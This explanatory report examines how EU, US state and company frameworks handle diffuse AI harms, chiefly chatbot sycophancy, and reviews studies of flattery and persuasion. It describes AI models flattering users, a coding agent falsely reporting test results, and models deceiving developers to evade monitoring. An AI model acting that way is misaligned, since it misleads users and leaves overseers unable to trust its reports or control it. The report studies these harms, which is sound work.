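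The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation. Under Article 7 it must consider how widely people use a system and how many people it could affect, so 20 million users would count in favour of listing the assistant. But a new use must belong to one of the annex's eight areas, which do not include general advice to adults, and its risk must at least equal that of the uses already listed. The Commission must review the areas by August 2028, and adding a ninth would require an amendment to the Act.

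### What disclosure leaves alone

Article 50 is the first binding rule that clearly applies to the assistant. The assistant's maker must let people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text so that a machine can recognise it. Other parts of the article require companies to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when a system reads their emotions. Makers of generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

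The company can meet both duties without changing what the assistant says about a user's plans. A label might help a little if people discount praise from a machine, but nearly all users already know the assistant is software, so they learn nothing from the label.

The company must also take measures to support AI literacy, meaning its staff's knowledge of what AI can do and how it can cause harm. Before the amendment, companies had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they need not guarantee any particular level. Training staff about flattery would be a good way to comply, but so would training them about data security. For most AI systems, this is the only duty under the Act, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The Act also encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

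### Which failures companies must report

A low-tier harm could still come to an authority's attention if companies had to report it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
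- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and two days in urgent cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as one purpose of the reporting, so that authorities can spot "potentially harmful patterns".

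The flattering assistant would produce no incident reports because it is not high-risk. Even if it were, overpaying for a kitchen would hardly count as serious harm to property. Authorities would then learn about flattery only after it had contributed to something like a death. The reports can help them find patterns among serious incidents, but not the series of minor failures that may have come before one.

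Article 3(61) of the Act defines a "widespread infringement" as one that harms the collective interests of individuals in several member states, and Article 73 gives it the two-day reporting deadline. But the conduct must already break EU law, so flattery that affects millions of people is not an infringement if no rule forbids it.

Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. This leaves another gap, because until then providers probably have little or nothing to report under Article 73.

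### Rules for the most capable models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of such models since August 2026.

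Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering diffuse harm. A systemic risk can arise from a model's reach, or from foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. A model that nudges 20 million people towards worse decisions by flattering them fits that description quite well. But the risk must also be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and less capable models also flatter their users. An authority would have to argue that a more capable model flatters more persuasively, or that people trust it with bigger decisions.

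The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to meet these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary tool. Providers can use another method, but they must still meet the legal duties.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it and assess it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write real-world scenarios of how each risk could arise.

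The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The chatbot that overpraises kitchens reaches a large population, but its flattery isn't strategic. Its maker could reasonably leave flattery out of this category, or assess it and find the risk acceptable. A more cautious company could list flattery as a further systemic risk to public health or society, since providers following the Code should also look for risks beyond the four it lists.

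Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists deception and misalignment as possible causes, and it asks providers to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. In most of the Act, a small failure counts only for the damage it does. But because this assessment covers tendencies, a coding agent's false report about a test could count as evidence of a more serious problem, even if the user lost only ten minutes.

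How much it counts depends mostly on the company, which chooses the tests and sets the level of acceptable risk. The AI Office can question those choices, and the Commission put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The amendment also gave the Office sole responsibility for most products that a company builds on its own model. If the flattering assistant is one of these, the same officials can examine the model, the product and complaints from every member state, but they can enforce only existing duties.

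### What other European laws might catch

The AI Act leaves consumer and data protection law in force, and large platforms also have duties under the Digital Services Act. Some of these rules apply whether or not the harm is significant.

Consumer law is probably the most promising option. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids business practices that breach professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A consumer authority does not need to show that anyone lost a large sum. It might have a case if an AI assistant flatters people into renewing their subscriptions, or praises a purchase that earns the assistant's maker a commission.

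The Directive concerns decisions about products, such as whether to buy, keep or pay for them. It would hardly apply to advice about a marriage or a new job, where no trader is selling the user anything. The company could also argue that an average consumer knows not to take a chatbot's compliments too seriously.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious negative effects on people's physical and mental well-being. An assistant with 20 million users is too small to be covered. A larger one would be covered only if it were a platform or search engine, or part of one, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously qualify. If an assistant does qualify, the 2026 amendment makes its risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for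 supervising it under the AI Act too. This assessment can consider effects across a whole population, which the ban on manipulation does not clearly cover.

Data protection law might apply if the assistant stores data about its users. If it records that a woman chats longer after praise and uses this to flatter her more, the company is processing personal data to influence her, so it needs a legal basis and must treat her fairly and openly. The rule on automated decisions would probably not help her, because it covers decisions that a system makes about a person, and here she decides for herself. If the assistant praises everyone in the same way, data protection law would restrict the flattery even less.

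Some laws do apply to the flattering assistant. Its maker might break consumer law over a subscription, data protection law over a stored profile, and the AI Act if it hid that the assistant was software. But a maker that earns no commission, builds no profiles and labels the assistant as software can probably keep costing its users €800 million a year without breaking any of these laws.

### Too loose or too heavy?

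In *Collective societal risks*, the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) sees this kind of gap as a blind spot and argues that EU rules should recognise the collective risks of AI, including its cumulative influence on behaviour, as a separate category. The Board wants authorities to apply the ban on manipulation consistently, clarify how the Digital Services Act covers influence on behaviour, and bring these risks into consumer policy. It does not call for a new law against flattery.

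The Act is also arguably not truly risk-based. It defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but nobody calculates either for each product. Companies look up the product's intended purpose instead. The full set of duties may therefore apply to a hiring tool with modest effects, while a general assistant with a larger total effect needs only a label. In Black and Baldwin's terms, the legislators scored types of use but mostly did not score the total harm from one model.

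The list has advantages, though. A small firm can check it without hiring a statistician, and two firms with the same product get the same answer. If every company had to estimate the total harm from its product, those with the most harmful products would have a reason to underestimate it. Article 6(3) already depends on self-assessment, and the more exact measure of risk that critics want would probably require more self-assessment or many more inspectors.

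Other critics, such as the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, find the Act too heavy. Legislators conceded part of this complaint in the preamble to the 2026 amendment, where they wrote that late standards and unprepared authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They delayed the high-risk duties, extended simplified procedures to more small and medium-sized companies, and moved machinery largely under its own sectoral law. The European Union says that these changes do not lower the level of protection, but for most of 2027 the high-risk rules will not protect people whom a hiring system misjudges.

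Both complaints can be right because they mostly concern different products. The burden falls on systems on the list, which does not include the flattering assistant. Postponing the duties on hiring software saves employers money but does nothing about flattery, and a narrow rule on flattery would add little to the cost of making a safe lift.

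## Where do frontier AI laws and company frameworks set the bar for serious harm?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These laws base a company's duties on the risk of a catastrophe, which legislators defined by the number of victims and the dollar value of the damage. The leading AI companies use a similar method in their own safety frameworks. The EU AI Act instead bases a company's duties mostly on what its product is for.

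### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

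A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm that meets three conditions:

- **Size.** More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses exceed $1 billion.
- **Unit.** It arises "from a single incident".
- **Conduct.** In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. Alternatively, it acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

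The flattering assistant costs its European users €800 million a year, which is not far short of a billion dollars. With a few million more users, the losses would pass that amount, but the assistant would still not count as a catastrophic risk, because flattery is not on the list of conduct and the losses are spread across millions of separate conversations.

The single-incident condition would exclude some harms even if the conduct were on the list. Suppose a shopping agent, working without supervision, learns to describe goods falsely and takes $40 from each of 30 million customers over a year. This is arguably theft by false pretence, which the law includes, and the total is $1.2 billion. But if each sale is an incident, each causes a loss of only $40. A company's lawyer would count each sale separately, while a prosecutor might say that the fault in the model is the incident. The law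 does not define "incident", so the result depends on whether the sales are counted together.

The bill's history supports the company's lawyer. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of false descriptions would easily count as a course of conduct, but legislators dropped that phrase, and a court could infer that they wanted the narrower test. The draft had also required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law requires fewer, which lowers the bar for sudden harm, but the narrower wording raises it for harm that accumulates.

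Harm can be serious even when it is spread across many incidents. If a model contributed to one death a week for two years, 104 people would die, but each incident would involve only one death.

There is still a reasonable case for the condition. If a word processor bug wasted $5 worth of time for each of 200 million users, it would cost a billion dollars, and a law that treated this as a catastrophe would be hard to take seriously. Tracing one disaster to a model is also easier than proving that the model caused a small part of many people's losses. California's legislators said in the bill's findings that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The bill leaves slower harms to other laws, such as consumer protection law and the separate state laws on chatbots for minors.

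### When a model's deception counts

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already come to harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and tampering with or stealing a model's weights when this leads to death or injury. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

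The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

This is the closest SB 53's reporting duty comes to treating a smaller failure as a warning of a serious one, but it leaves out nearly all minor deception. A coding agent that falsely tells a customer that it ran a test deceives a user, not its developer. If the same agent works inside the developer's company, it does deceive the developer, but it subverts a control only if the test was part of one. Even then, the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

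That last condition is circular, because a developer has to report a case only if the case already demonstrates the higher risk. Nobody is certain whether minor deception and serious misalignment share a cause, and reports from several companies would help settle the question. But a developer that regards false test reports as mere sloppiness will file nothing, and the state will have no data to challenge that view.

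The exception for evaluations is easier to defend. Developers test whether their models will deceive them by creating situations that encourage deception. If every successful deception in these tests counted as an official incident, developers would have a reason to run fewer of them.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to leave promises about flattery out of it. A state department must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but it does not have to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe.

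### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53. When the governor signed it in December 2025, its threshold was at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the whole text, copying California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two.

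| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
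| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

New York narrowed a useful reporting rule when it copied California. The version signed in December 2025 required developers to report any "safety incident", which JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as an event that provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The evidence could come from a model's autonomous behaviour or from failed safeguards. An event could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. A pattern of false reports by a coding agent might have qualified if research had linked such reports to something worse. New York kept the faster deadline but now applies it to a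 shorter list of events.

The audit is Illinois's main addition. Neither of the other states requires one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer will see unredacted documents and check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties. Those duties concern catastrophic risk, so an auditor who noticed that a model flattered its users would probably have no reason to mention it.

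### What the British institute stopped looking at

The UK has no comparable law on frontier models, but it has a government institute that tests them. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

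Severity was only part of the reason. In his Munich speech that day (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), Kyle said that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", and that they do not decide what counts as discrimination. His argument is about who should settle a political dispute, and it would apply even if biased AI did enormous damage. It applies much less to a coding agent's false report, since anyone with the agent's log can check whether the test ran. Neither the press release nor the speech mentioned flattery.

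Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that a UK government agency had dropped its focus on bias in AI (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The agency never punished anyone for bias, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its testing was not a barrier to selling AI. But without its research, there is less evidence of bias. If a model rates older job applicants slightly lower, no single applicant can tell, and someone has to compare thousands of applications to find out.

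The one subject Kyle kept that bears on small failures is how AI could undermine human control. The institute's scientists can therefore study minor deception as a possible sign that a model will escape control, even if they have no interest in such small harm to users.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI sets a much higher bar than the states do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, at least a hundred times California's financial threshold. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

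The framework commits OpenAI to test its models for certain dangerous abilities, which it calls Tracked Categories. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model. To become a Tracked Category, an ability must create a risk that is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm;
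- measurable by tests;
- severe, by the definition above;
- "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021;
- "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that nobody can feasibly put it right.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and three other categories, rating each from low to critical. When OpenAI rated GPT‑4o in 2024, persuasion was the only category in which the model reached "medium". The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the new version also dropped the two lowest ratings because, according to OpenAI, they had played no part in its decisions.

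OpenAI said it removed the persuasion category because the risks did not meet its criteria, which require severe harm, and because many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists three replacements: the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave), a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

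OpenAI did not apply each of the five criteria to persuasion, but the last would be hard to meet. Persuasion usually works slowly, and people can change their minds back. If a chatbot moved a million people a little further towards a false belief each month, nobody would feel severe harm at any particular moment, and someone could still plausibly correct the belief at every stage. The criterion therefore has much the same effect as California's single-incident test. It might cover a slow harm that nobody could undo, but diffuse harms from flattery would rarely qualify.

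Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had considered the persuasion category one of the best things about the framework's first version. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, the second tier, which covers abilities that don't meet the five criteria but might contribute to severe harm.

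Mowshowitz's complaint is strong because the second tier exists for risks that a company doesn't yet know how to measure, including a model's tendency to undermine safeguards through deception. Minor deception can therefore matter under the framework, though mainly as evidence about a dangerous model. Once a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI may have to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One way to do this is to show that the model has given very few signs of deception or scheming.

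### Manipulation returns in 2026

OpenAI's documents cover harmful manipulation again because of the law. The EU's Code of Practice requires providers that follow it to assess this risk, and in May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its obligations in Europe and California. The framework uses California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion, so OpenAI now works with two definitions of grave harm.

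OpenAI's framework divides three of its four risks into numbered tiers according to what a model can do, but has no tiers for the fourth, harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. Monitoring makes sense for influence campaigns, since investigators can look for many accounts pushing the same story. It works less well for flattery, because a single flattering conversation looks much like any friendly one and investigators have no culprit to find.

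The tiers for loss of control do mention deception. A model in the first tier deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to, while a model in the second can reliably avoid detection. A coding agent that regularly invents test results without any prompting, but does it so clumsily that any engineer who opens the log will notice, matches neither description. The tiers measure how well a model can deceive and largely ignore how often it does. If the frequency of small lies is what gives warning of larger ones, OpenAI's scale would miss it. (The company says that most of these tiers may still change substantially.)

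*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also revising the older framework, after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level. Developments related to hacking prompted the revision, so there is little reason to expect it to restore persuasion to the framework.

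In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It evidently thought it understood manipulation well enough to start measuring it, if only roughly.

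The gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", and it narrowed its thresholds to the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added a further set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. A model that helped a government swing an election could reach the manipulation threshold, but one that persuaded millions of people to buy more expensive kitchens would not, because choosing a kitchen is not a high-stakes situation.

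Anthropic has relied mostly on training to limit flattery and manipulation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but judged persuasion too poorly understood for firm commitments. Its February 2026 rewrite of the policy kept the focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and sabotage. Anthropic instead addresses flattery and manipulation in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter or manipulate users, or tell even white lies.

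A rule of this kind has no minimum number of victims, so it covers even the smallest harm in any conversation. But a breach does not automatically oblige Anthropic to hold back a model. OpenAI's Model Spec has the same strength and weakness. It already had a rule against sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic model.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT‑4o on 24 April 2025, nine days after it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. On 29 April it published a short account of what went wrong, followed by a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

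The update combined a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

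Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet added their work to the release process.

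The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured whether users liked the model's answers, which was also what training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people at their own expense would do well in both. An independent check would have needed to measure whether the advice was good.

The experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release came closer to catching the problem. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because its numbers were favourable and the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

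OpenAI completed the release on Friday. By Sunday, users' complaints and the company's own monitoring had revealed the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been available for less than a week, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

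OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was people's impressions. It also planned to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, and give more weight to human testers' judgement. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would now announce even small updates.

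None of this went through the Preparedness Framework, which covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Keeping persuasion as a Tracked Category would probably not have helped either, because that category concerned how well a model could change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what people already think.

The quick rollback is good evidence for the view that companies can be left to deal with small harms. OpenAI had reasonably ranked flattery below bioweapons, and when flattery became a problem, the company fixed it for every user within days. No agency could have moved so fast. The state laws would not have helped, because such an update is neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident under any of them.

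But besides ranking sycophancy low, OpenAI had no release test for it, so in practice nobody measured the problem, even though the company had a rule against it. Like the environmental agencies in Black and Baldwin's survey, OpenAI relied on complaints. It found out largely because the flattery was so crude that users noticed within two days.

Users might not have noticed a smaller change. Suppose an update raised the share of answers in which the model agrees with a user's false belief from 20% to 25%, and each of 500 million users expressed one such belief a week. The model would then endorse 25 million more false beliefs every week, and few users would notice. A good test for sycophancy would detect the change before release, so the tests OpenAI promised matter more than the speed of its rollback. No state law requires the company to keep running those tests or to publish the results.

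## How much harm do minor AI failures do when added up?

Small harms can add up to a large one only if many people are exposed to them, and chatbots reach very many people. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). Researchers have only recently begun to measure the effect on each user, and they know least about how long it lasts.

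### How often models take the user's side

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends testing to personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. Its test, ELEPHANT, is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that people try to keep up in front of others. It checks for five ways a model can protect a user's face too much.

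For four of these, they put 3,027 requests for advice to eight models and compared the answers with human ones.

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedging the advice | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting ways to cope instead of ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The fifth behaviour is approving of bad conduct. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side in 42% of cases. For example, after one person found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree, GPT‑4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

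These figures show that models are much gentler than human advisers, but gentleness often does no harm. Someone who panics when a friend doesn't text back may need reassurance more than criticism. The results may also depend on how people reach the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapted ELEPHANT to compare answers from the public chat interface with those from the API that programmers use. If the two differ, a regulator who tests a model through the API may get a figure that is wrong for the chat interface.

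### What flattery does to a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether flattery changes people's behaviour. In two, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

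After the live chats, the flattered participants rated themselves about one point (25%) higher than the other group did on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined quarrels produced larger effects, of up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of the flattered ones apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Even so, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

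In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a human had written a reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. This suggests that the EU AI Act's disclosure rule may do little to reduce AI's influence on people's judgement.

However, the experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery, because they compared a flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user's actions. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Suppose that people who talked to no chatbot would rate their willingness to apologise at 4.8, and that the flattering chatbot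 lowers this to 4.6 while the condemning one raises it to 5.1. The experiment would find a gap of 0.5 points, although flattery had caused only 0.2 points of that.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which makes such a chatbot harder to build than it sounds. They also asked about intentions shortly after the conversation, and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

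### Better than no advice?

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who talked to no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it flattered people in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ.) Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further in the direction they already favoured. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used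 the chatbot were somewhat more accurate than people who decided alone.

This is probably because even a flattering answer contains useful facts and a few objections that the user hadn't considered. The more sycophantic chatbot still did less to bring people together than the less sycophantic one, but its users ended up no further apart than people with no chatbot.

So the size of the harm depends on what the chatbot is compared with, and the right comparison depends on the decision being made. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot at all needs to know how users compare with non-users. A regulator considering a rule against flattery needs to compare the chatbot with a less flattering version of itself. The hypothetical assistant that overpraises kitchens could leave its average user better off than having no assistant, but still cost that user money that a franker assistant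 would have saved.

Neither study covers everything people worry about. Flattery may do more damage in a quarrel than in an investment decision, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few independent facts to add. The economic tasks cover many more kinds of decision, but they are short, and participants had little pride at stake.

### After three weeks and after a year

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects build up. They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, and a fourth group used no chatbot.

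By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equally satisfied.

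The flattered group did not spend less time with other people, become less humble or report worse emotional well-being. The researchers also chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or dropping a friend, so ordinary use might have weaker effects. These results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, so they don't show whether people who used the sycophantic one were worse off than people with no chatbot.

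Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even effects this small can matter across hundreds of millions of users. That may be right, but only if the effect persists outside a study that pays people to hold the conversations. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether dissatisfaction grows, levels off or disappears as the novelty fades.

There is one longer study of companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use had slightly lower well-being, which was mostly linked to spending less time with others in person. The links were very small. One standard deviation more use at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

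This study cannot show what caused what, because people who are growing lonelier may turn to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of participants also did not complete the second survey, and they may differ from those who did. A randomised trial would avoid the first problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

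### Persuasion that fades

Persuasion trials give better evidence of how long an effect lasts, because several research teams contacted participants again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told language models to change British people's minds on political questions. A conversation with GPT‑4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

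*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a larger effect that shrank even more. AI moved people by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, compared with 7.3 for human experts. When the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' was no longer detectable. The researchers also compared Claude with professional fundraisers at asking people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

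Fading limits how much harm can accumulate. Suppose that one conversation a month shifts a person's opinion by one point, and that 40% of any shift survives each further month. Over many months, the total (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ...) approaches 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. Without fading, it would reach 12 points after a year. But daily conversations leave less time for each shift to fade, so at the same monthly rate of fading they would add up to about 33 points if each one worked as well as the first. Later conversations would probably have less effect, but none of these trials tested that.

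AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, though it notes that such conversations may be hard to scale up outside a paid survey.

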